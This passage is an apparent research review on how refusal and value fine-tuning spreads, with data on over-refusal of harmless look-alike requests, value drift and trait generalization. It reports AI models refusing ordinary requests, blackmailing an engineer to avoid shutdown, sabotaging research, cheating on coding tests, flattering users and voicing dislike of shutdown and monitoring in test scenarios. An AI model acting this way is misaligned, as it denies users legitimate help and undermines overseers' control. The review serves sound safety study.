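*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the early rise in refusals by adding up the probability that a model gave to a fixed list of refusal openings, such as "I apologize". For an ordinary request about how hurricanes form, this total reached about 10 percent in the early and middle stages of training. The average over 300 ordinary requests also rose sharply.

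The model still answered such requests, but a slight change in wording could have made it refuse. The list also included openings such as "No," that can begin a good answer, so the measure may overstate the risk.

The paper explains the spread with an approximate formula for how one training step affects another request. If the model trains on request x with answer y, the log-probability of y as an answer to another request x′ changes by about

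Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss at the model's output for x. K measures how much a weight change that alters the output for x also alters the output for x′. A converts the result into log-probabilities. If K is zero, learning to refuse x has no effect on the output for x′.

The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful requests and look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high throughout training. Refusal training therefore did not teach the model to treat the two groups differently, and each training step on a harmful request also made the model more likely to refuse look-alikes. The analysis covers only the first token of the answer, although that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

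If training runs for several epochs, most of the spread should come early. Each epoch applies the same kind of step, but G shrinks as the model learns to expect the refusal. This is an inference from the formula, and the paper did not test it by varying the number of epochs.

### Harmless wording becomes a cue for refusing

A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers, because a model that learns to refuse the whole request may start refusing any request that contains them.

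To test how far refusal training spreads to harmless requests, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, an uncensored Llama-3 model refused 4 percent of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It also refused 96 percent of much looser rewordings, which could leave out several details.

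Adding harmless examples to the training, weighted four times as heavily as the refusals, reduced these refusal rates to 71 percent for the close versions and 45 percent for the loose ones. The model had learned to refuse more than the exact requests in the training set, but it refused less often as the wording moved further from them.

To find which tokens in a request influenced the model, Kim and Kim blanked out one at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response changed. In a model trained on responses that opened with a refusal, the influential tokens reflected the request's meaning in only 7 of 79 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They were risky-sounding words in 48 and carried little meaning in the other 24. When the training responses gave only the reason for refusing, the influential tokens reflected the meaning in 78 of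 the 79.

They also attached the opening refusal only to training requests that contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88 to 72 percent. When it was "steal", Mistral-7B's compliance with harmless questions about stealing fell from 68 to 40 percent.

The effect sometimes spread beyond the chosen word. Llama's compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60 to 42 percent when the refusals were attached to any of the four other words. A few dozen refusals on one topic can reduce compliance on another, though both topics are among those that appear in harmful requests.

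### Training on the reason without the refusal

Most refusals in safety datasets consist of a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason. Kim and Kim varied these parts but kept the 256 requests, the general data and the ten epochs the same. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|
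| Refusal statement, then reason | 40% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 45% |
| Refusal statement only | 46% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 55% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 56% |
| Reason only | 65% |
| First sentence of the reason only | 69% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 75% |

All of these versions of the model answered at most 6 percent of harmful requests on each safety test. Shorter responses do not explain the improvement, because the first sentence of a reason was about as long as a refusal statement.

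The result for "Thank you for asking!" is the most revealing because the phrase itself contains no refusal. It appeared in training only in responses to harmful requests, so the model could learn to start with it whenever a request sounded risky and then continue as it had in training. On the pipe question, the version trained this way thanked the user and warned that plumbing could be dangerous.

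This fits the second view. A stock opening is the same for every harmful request, so a model can predict it from a crude cue. Reasons for refusing differ between, say, counterfeiting and poisoning, so the model has to use the content of the request to predict them. The best results came from reasons that named the requested action, which require the most attention to content.

Training on reasons alone made models somewhat less safe than training on a statement and a reason. Mistral-7B answered 6 and 8 percent of harmful requests on the two tests after training on reasons that named the action, compared with 1 and 0 percent after training on both. The effect on general ability was small and inconsistent. Llama's MMLU score was about six points lower with reasons alone than with both, while Mistral's was about four points higher.

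### Why matched harmless examples work better than generic ones

A developer can also counter over-refusal by adding examples that the model should answer. Xue and colleagues compared adding about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, with adding 248 harmless versions of the harmful training requests. The table shows how often the uncensored Llama-3 model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones.

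| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard look-alikes refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 83% | 0.5% | 4% |

The second view predicts this difference because matched examples contradict a rule such as "refuse anything worded like these requests", while general examples rarely do. Mai and Kaczér's copied examples contradicted a similar rule about bad advice.

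Another comparison supports this explanation more directly. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with rewordings that could leave out one detail, the refusal rate for everyday requests rose from 21 to 55 percent. Freer rewordings raised it to 60 percent, about as high as with the 22,000 general examples.

Matching does not explain why the model trained with general examples refused nearly every mathematics problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also mixed refusals with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, and its models still answered most look-alikes. Repetition could explain part of the difference. The 248 matched examples came from the harmful requests, so there were probably only a few hundred refusals. If every training step drew equally on both datasets, the model would have seen each refusal about 90 times for each pass through the general data. Xue and colleagues do not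 give enough detail to check this.

The training method also mattered. After training with reinforcement learning and general data, the same model refused no mathematics problems and only 7 percent of everyday requests, but it still refused 98 percent of the hard look-alikes.

Wang and colleagues tried matched examples with *STAR-1*. For each of the 1,000 harmful requests, they asked GPT-4o for a harmless one with a similar structure, and 915 passed their checks. Adding up to 915 of these raised correct compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, averaged over two models. Reasoning scores rose from 56.3 to 57.2 percent, but the safety rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent, so unsafe responses became about 60 percent more common.

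With all 915 examples, five epochs take about 75 training steps instead of 40, and only about half the examples are harmful requests. The improvement could come partly from these changes as well as from the contrast between the requests.

Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones may reduce unnecessary refusals much less when those requests come from an unrelated source. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added some from XSTest, a public test, to its training mixture. The average compliance rate on four other tests rose from 72 to 78 percent for Qwen2.5-7B but did not change for two other models. The three models still refused between 16 and 26 percent of the requests in XSTest, although some of those requests were in their training data.

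Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing any safe requests into preference training. Their main aim was to make models resist attacks, and the 3.7-point loss in safety that Wang and colleagues found shows why that aim could lead to different advice. A developer has to decide how many extra refusals of harmless questions to accept for each harmful answer prevented.

### Why the order of training matters

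If refusals spread because the model treats harmful requests and harmless look-alikes as similar, it makes sense to teach it the difference before refusal training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* did this in a short stage with 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes. This stage trained roughly the first half of the network to produce similar internal activity for requests in the same group and dissimilar activity for requests in different groups, while the later layers stayed fixed.

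The paper proves that, under several simplifying assumptions, the spread between two requests has an upper limit of approximately

K(x′, x) ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀQh(x),

plus a small error. Here h is the internal activity at the chosen layer, Q determines how much each part of that activity counts, and c is a constant. Making the activity less alike lowers the limit. The measured value of K between harmful requests and look-alikes did fall substantially.

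| Model | Look-alikes answered, without and with the extra stage | Safe responses to harmful requests | Average on five ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 88% | 72% → 81% | 60% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 88% | 95% → 94% | 65% → 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% → 92% | 93% → 91% | 65% → 61% |

The averages for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones leave out XSTest, which the researchers used in training. After the extra training stage, the two larger models gave worse answers to general questions, winning only 46 percent of comparisons with models trained without it.

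Usually, a model learns to refuse while it still treats harmful and harmless requests alike, so its refusals spread to harmless requests and have to be undone later. If the model learns to separate the two first, there is less to undo. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works. But the extra stage also used a different training objective, and the paper includes no run with the stages reversed, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the order.

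The effect of order was clearer in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, but that experiment trained models to decline requests in both stages.

### Careful answers in place of refusals

The examples in *FalseReject* teach a model to distinguish a safe reading of a request from an unsafe one, answer the safe one in detail, and explain the concern about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on general data alone with models trained on general data plus 1,300 of these examples.

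For Llama-3-8B, the share of useful responses rose from 57 to 99 percent on the researchers' own test set, but only from 45 to 65 percent on a test from another source. Part of the improvement was therefore specific to how the researchers had written their requests.

A second experiment used reasoning examples as the general data. Llama-3-8B trained on these alone gave safe responses to only 17 percent of one set of harmful requests. Adding the 1,300 look-alikes raised this to 100 percent, even though they were harmless requests with answers that did not refuse. Caution can therefore spread from harmless requests to harmful ones, as well as from harmful to harmless.

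The scoring somewhat overstates how well these models do. A careful partial answer counts as safe when the request is harmful and as useful when it is harmless, so a model that gave only such answers could get full marks for both safety and usefulness.

OpenAI made a related change with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier refusal training taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training judges the response, and its reinforcement learning stage multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose someone asks how much current is needed to light a firework. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

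| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for building an igniter | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and safety advice | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Under this reward, refusing anything that sounds risky is no longer a simple rule that fits the training well. OpenAI reported that models answered such ambiguous requests more helpfully and that their unsafe responses were less severe. A model could still learn another crude rule, such as adding a warning to every answer, and tests that count only refusals would not detect it.

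### More examples or more repeats?

Kim and Kim repeated their main experiment with larger safety sets, again training for ten epochs. The table shows the share of look-alikes that the models answered, averaged over all four.

| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Statement, then reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 47% | 70% |
| 512 | 39% | 42% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 43% | 63% |
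| 2,048 | 30% | 41% | 62% |

Every run showed the model each example ten times, so more repetition cannot explain the growing over-refusal. If the general data stayed at 1,024 examples, as the description implies, safety examples rose from 20 to 67 percent of the training data and training steps rose from 200 to 480, and either change could have contributed.

The steepest fall came with refusal statements alone, where the requests differed but the answers were much the same, so adding examples mainly repeated the answer. The experiment with 15 refusal statements is a cleaner test of repeated wording, because the requests, reasons and epochs stayed the same. Varying the statement raised the share of harmless look-alikes that Llama answered from 40 to 55 percent. A developer with only 1,000 refusals could easily vary the openings of those refusals in this way.

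Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation for the over-refusal. Kim and Kim trained models ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters in the same way. After training on a statement and a reason, the smallest and largest models each answered 49 percent of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. If memorized refusals caused over-refusal by using up capacity, the smallest model should have answered far fewer.

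Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested preference training with many more examples. Most of the safety gain came from the first 2,000. After training on 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of a broad set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 70 percent of a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed even after 100,000 examples, although its multiple-choice scores fell by about 10 percent.

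They conclude that general performance suffers from about 10,000 examples onwards, though the threshold varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B began refusing more often after only about 2,000 examples, and its refusal rate passed 20 percent near 4,000. Its scores on open-ended questions also dropped sharply, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. This pattern looks more like over-refusal than forgetting, because the open-ended test measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one, so a refusal would score badly even if the model knew the answer.

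These doses also contained a good deal of hidden repetition. The researchers expanded 2,949 harmful requests to 61,830 by rewriting them in the style of known attacks, so a model could train on many versions of the same request, each paired with a safe answer. The results cannot show whether the harm came from new requests or from reworded repeats.

These comparisons all varied the number, wording or kind of examples, but not the number of epochs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes closest to testing repetition, with checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B from three epochs of training on the same data. As training continued, the model refused more harmful requests, but also many more harmless requests that resemble them. However, later checkpoints had also received more training steps, and the paper includes no run of the same length on fresh examples.

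## Whether values beyond refusal shift

A change in values is harder to notice than over-refusal because the user still gets an answer. After safety training, a model might answer questions about savings fluently and correctly, yet steer every user towards government bonds because it has become more cautious in general.

### Caution about money

The experiment closest to this worry used far fewer examples than the 1,000 refusals. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) took about 60 questions and answers each on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They used three quarters of these examples to fine-tune a version of the open model Mistral, training a separate copy on each principle and another on all three. Then they asked each copy 100 times how much of $10 it would stake on a gamble with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it.

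The original model staked $6.98 on average, and the copy trained on all three principles staked $1.82. When asked directly, this copy described itself as risk-averse in about 98 percent of its answers. Its score on a small test of general ability did not change significantly.

The expected result is $10 whatever the model stakes, so a smaller stake is not a mistake. But the caution carried over to more realistic choices. When the researchers gave the models figures from past recessions and asked them to divide money between a share fund and Treasury notes, the share fund's portion fell from 43 to 4 percent. Telling the models to love risk did not remove the difference between them.

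Another test suggests real harm. The models read transcripts of company earnings calls and predicted whether each company would invest more. The copies trained on a single principle made more informative forecasts than the original model, but the forecasts of the copy trained on all three principles had no significant relationship with the companies' later spending. Its average forecast was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. "No change" and "no information" both counted as zero, so this copy may often have declined to judge, which would be similar to over-refusal.

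The copy trained on all three principles also saw three times as many examples as the others, so its greater caution could come from the extra training. Ouyang and colleagues had no comparison model trained on 180 examples without moral content, and they did not vary the number of epochs. The copy trained only on harmlessness staked exactly $5 all 100 times, which looks more like a stock reply than an attitude to risk.

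Risk attitudes are also hard to measure in language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, but the models' preferences varied inconsistently with the wording of the prompt. They also showed that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, so a developer who notices unwanted caution may be able to correct it.

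### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested how far training on good behaviour carries over to other situations. In some fictional scenarios, its earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop this and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

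Researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The AI also resisted the temptation in these answers, but it explained why more often.

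A third dataset put the user in the difficult position instead. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should act with less human approval, and the model gives careful advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | — | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
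| The same method, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. Changing who faced the dilemma can't fully explain this. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and when the researchers left out that step, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered more.

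This fits the second view. A transcript in which an AI gets on with its work is consistent with many rules, including "ignore emails about affairs". Adding an explanation rules out most of them. Kim and Kim found something similar with refusals. Models trained on refusals that gave specific reasons answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than models trained on stock refusals did.

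Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for misbehaviour in situations unlike the training scenarios. Training on test-like scenarios nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the original tests but did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice did best overall. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

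The effects of the narrow training did not spread, and Kutasov and colleagues do not report that it made the model worse elsewhere. They still consider such training risky, because a model that has learned to pass a test can have a wider problem that the test no longer detects. The audit looked for misconduct, so a model that had become duller or more prone to moralizing could still have done well.

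The released models differed in many ways besides this dataset. The experiments also used thousands of varied transcripts and did not compare different numbers of epochs, so they cannot show what repeating a small set would do.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues had more success training a model on documents without example answers to users. These were discussions of Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, and few resembled the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers suspect that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

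OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging result with a different collection of documents. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly, then trained both on mathematics and coding. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The two models did not differ consistently on more realistic conversations and tasks, although the first did better on a blackmail test.

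The models in this experiment received no safety training afterwards, whereas Anthropic's did in some runs, and the two experiments used different documents. But training on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AIs had little effect on the models' behavior in realistic tests, so even a large amount of narrow material does not always change a model's character.

### Training one value at a time

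Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, investigated what else changes when developers train a model to express a particular value, such as honesty or empathy. They took four public collections of paired answers, picked out pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value, and trained models to prefer that answer. They did this for 15 values and eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA for five epochs.

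The models also expressed values related to the ones they were trained for, such as innovation after training for creativity and fairness after training for justice. Training for values such as empathy, honesty and legality made models refuse more harmful requests, even though many of the training examples did not come from safety datasets. Training for creativity reduced refusals, even more than training for deception or violence did.

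Fine-tuning on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more inclined to validate what users told them, which can become flattery. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics problems hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

It is less clear that training caused the changes in refusals and language, because the trained models were also instructed to express the target value in those tests. The table shows how often the target value appeared in the models' answers to questions about political issues, averaged over the 15 values.

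| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In models that already followed instructions, training alone had little effect, even after five epochs on thousands of pairs. Most of the change came from the instruction. The extra validation appeared whichever value the researchers chose, so it may come from something the 15 runs shared, such as the style of the public datasets.

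The training method can matter as well as the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) used the same set of preferred and rejected answers with different training methods and found that the methods led models to express different values.

Training can also produce preferences that its examples never mention. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which models trained to claim they were conscious began to express sadness about being shut down and dislike of having their reasoning monitored. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks, so the training may have changed what they said about themselves more than how they acted. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models.

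### Opinions that a model knows but won't state

A model may also seem to have lost its understanding of other people's values when it has only stopped talking about them. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions that people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa had already answered. They scored each model's answer as

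1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

On a four-point question with a survey average of 2, for example, an answer of 3 scores 0.67.

When a model refused, the researchers calculated its expected answer from the probabilities it gave the numbered options at the first token of its reply. On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, these expected answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely.

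The researchers call this an alignment veto: safety training blocks an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it. The training of one model, OLMo-32B, supports this. Over three successive stages, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 percent, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. When the researchers removed the internal signal for refusal, models gave the answers they had been withholding.

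The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 questions that other models had rated as sensitive. The results for OLMo-32B and from removing the refusal signal are better evidence that the knowledge survives.

On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, so suppression doesn't explain those bad answers. Zahraei and colleagues think that only different training data would help. Safety training also doesn't have to block so many answers. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than ordinary ones, and its answers to the sensitive ones were the most accurate of any model's.

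A model that stops discussing religion or sexuality after fine-tuning on the 1,000 refusals may still retain its knowledge of those subjects. The user gets no answer either way, but a developer can restore the answers far more easily if the knowledge is still there.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a narrow habit that spread in ChatGPT. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's responses. The models were using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

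The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so mentions were almost 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. During reinforcement learning, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had tended to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as goblins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions.

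The habit then returned through the training data. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had by then retired the personality, removed the reward and begun to filter the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

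This loop is a form of repetition that counting epochs would not detect. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" might spread in the same way if a developer trains the next model on answers from the current model that include the phrase. However, OpenAI reconstructed the goblins' history afterwards and did not measure experimentally how much of the increase came from reused answers.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the initial spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned copies of two small models to mention goblins, giving each copy one of 15 standing instructions, such as to act as a helpful assistant or a playful mentor. They repeated this with three other habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests. Before training, they measured how much each instruction changed the model's internal activity compared with no instruction.

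Habits spread more widely when the instruction had changed the activity less. The average correlation between the size of the change and how narrowly the habit was confined was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences all its other roles, so training that alters the default affects them all, while training in an unusual role mostly affects that role.

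Developers usually train refusals in or near the default setting, because they want the model to refuse no matter what role it is playing. By this account, any side effects of the 1,000 refusals on tone or attitude should also spread widely.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to largely limit a habit to the instruction used in training. After goblin training as "a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that instruction and 39 percent under others. When they mixed in answers that the original model had written with no instruction, goblins appeared in 63 percent of answers under the training instruction but only 4 percent under the others. For refusals, a developer could mix in the original model's answers to harmless requests, although the experiment did not test this.

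### Good traits can spread too

If narrow training can spread a verbal tic or, as in emergent misalignment, bad conduct, it may also spread good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

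The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the share of attempts without cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. The gain on a general test of misalignment was too small to be significant.

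This is good evidence that training in one domain can improve conduct in others. It is weaker evidence about training on refusals, because the researchers wrote conversations in which a blanket refusal would be a poor answer. Typically, the model had to weigh competing interests or admit uncertainty while remaining useful. A set of 1,000 refusals gives it hardly any practice at this, so any trait that spread to other domains might be closer to caution than to good judgement.

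The trained model was also more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. But for that test, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from ordinary reinforcement learning rather than from the beneficial traits.

### The case for explained judgement over narrow rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps. One reason it gives is that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of who it is.

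Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs, and carry that attitude into other conversations. In the second view's terms, "protect yourself" is a short description that fits all the training examples.

The results on goblins, beneficial traits and claims of consciousness support the premise that narrow training can have broad effects, but it doesn't always. In Anthropic's own experiments, training on thousands of transcripts of good behaviour under temptation barely changed how the model behaved in unfamiliar situations. Zhao and colleagues' account may explain this, because those transcripts gave the AI an unusual role with strong goals of its own, while giving ordinary advice is closer to its default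 role. Nobody has tested that explanation on Anthropic's data.

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for scenarios close to the training ones, where adding reasons to the answers cut misbehaviour from 15 to 3 percent. But reasons alone did not make the training carry over to the broader audit. The model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios also learned from answers with reasons, yet it did worse on that audit than the model trained on advice. Varied situations seem to matter too.

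No study here tested this example directly. An experiment could train one model always to recommend professional help and another to do so only when it helps the person, then see which one protects itself at the user's expense in conversations about tax or travel. The closest result is Ouyang and colleagues' cautious investor, but it came from a mixture of three principles rather than a single rule.

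Askell and colleagues also say that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and give a user less room to argue the model out of them. They recommend firm rules where mistakes would be severe, and they keep a short list of things that Claude should never do. A developer could accept their whole argument and still train a model to refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, while using explanations and varied examples for questions about household chemicals.

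## What predicts the side effects before training ends

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the 1,000 refusals for two epochs and plans eight more. Testing the model on other kinds of request after every epoch would reveal many side effects, but no test covers everything people ask. Researchers have proposed several signals that take less work to measure, but most of the evidence for them comes from data other than refusals.

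### A straight line from trained topics to other topics

One possible predictor is how often the model shows the trained behaviour on the topics in the training set. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show a bad trait, which was giving unsafe advice in some runs and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) in others. They did not test refusal.

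After training a model on bad medical advice, for example, researchers counted how often it gave unsafe answers to new medical questions (in-domain) and to questions about home repairs or cooking (out-of-domain). Another language model judged the answers. Each run gave one pair of percentages, and the pairs fell close to a straight line after a probit transform.

The probit transform uses the bell curve. It replaces a percentage with the point on the curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the area to its left. So 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Going from 98 to 99.9 percent is a step of about 1, as large as going from 50 to 84. If z stands for a transformed rate, the line is

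z(out-of-domain) = α + β · z(in-domain),

where β is the slope and α the intercept. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the intercept is −0.5 (invented numbers). If a trait appears in 84 percent of in-domain answers, z is 0.99. Then 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.5 is about 0.10, which converts back to 54 percent of answers on the other topic.

| In-domain rate | z | Predicted z elsewhere | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
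| 16% | −0.99 | −1.10 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.73 | 77% |

Rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent have no finite probit, so the researchers used (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) as the rate when k of n answers had the trait.

For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line fitted to the runs of all five models accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the transformed rates. Changing the learning rate, the LoRA width or a penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the slope changed by at most 0.13 across the LoRA widths and penalties tested. Models trained more gently gave bad advice about home repairs less often, mainly because they had learned less of the bad medical advice.

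The fit is close partly because the runs varied so widely. The highest learning rate was a million times the lowest, so some models learned almost nothing and others learned the trait thoroughly. A developer comparing a few similar runs would probably find a weaker relationship.

Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the lines on four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. OLMo-3-7B was one exception to the shared line. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

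The rates also depend on the judge's instructions. The judge marked 25.4 percent of 547,156 answers as unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, and 4.3 percent of the same answers under instructions from an earlier study. Both sets of instructions gave roughly straight lines, but a developer can't use a line fitted with one set to predict rates measured with another.

### Training only the later layers

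A model processes text through a series of layers, and the models in these experiments had between 28 and 64. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons for unsafe advice.

A lower slope matters most once the model has learned the trait well. With an intercept of −0.5, slopes of 0.6 and 0.35 both predict an out-of-domain rate of 31 percent when the in-domain rate is 50 percent. When the in-domain rate is 98 percent, they predict 77 and 59 percent. The measurements show a similar pattern in pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by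 28 points in the 376 where both in-domain rates were at least 50 percent.

The method did not keep sycophancy from spreading. It appeared about as often on new topics as on the trained ones, whichever layers were trained. The method could also limit the spread of learning that a developer wants to carry over. In a reading comprehension test, training later layers weakened the link between scores on the trained kind of passage and scores on other kinds. Refusals need to carry over to new kinds of harmful request, so a developer who trains only the last layers would have to check that refusals still do so.

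### Would refusals follow a line?

For refusals, the in-domain rate would be how often the model refuses new harmful requests, and the out-of-domain rate would be how often it refuses harmless ones. The in-domain rate can't predict the out-of-domain rate across different datasets, because Kim and Kim's models refused nearly all harmful requests but varied widely in how many harmless requests resembling them they answered. Each refusal dataset would therefore need its own line relating the two rates.

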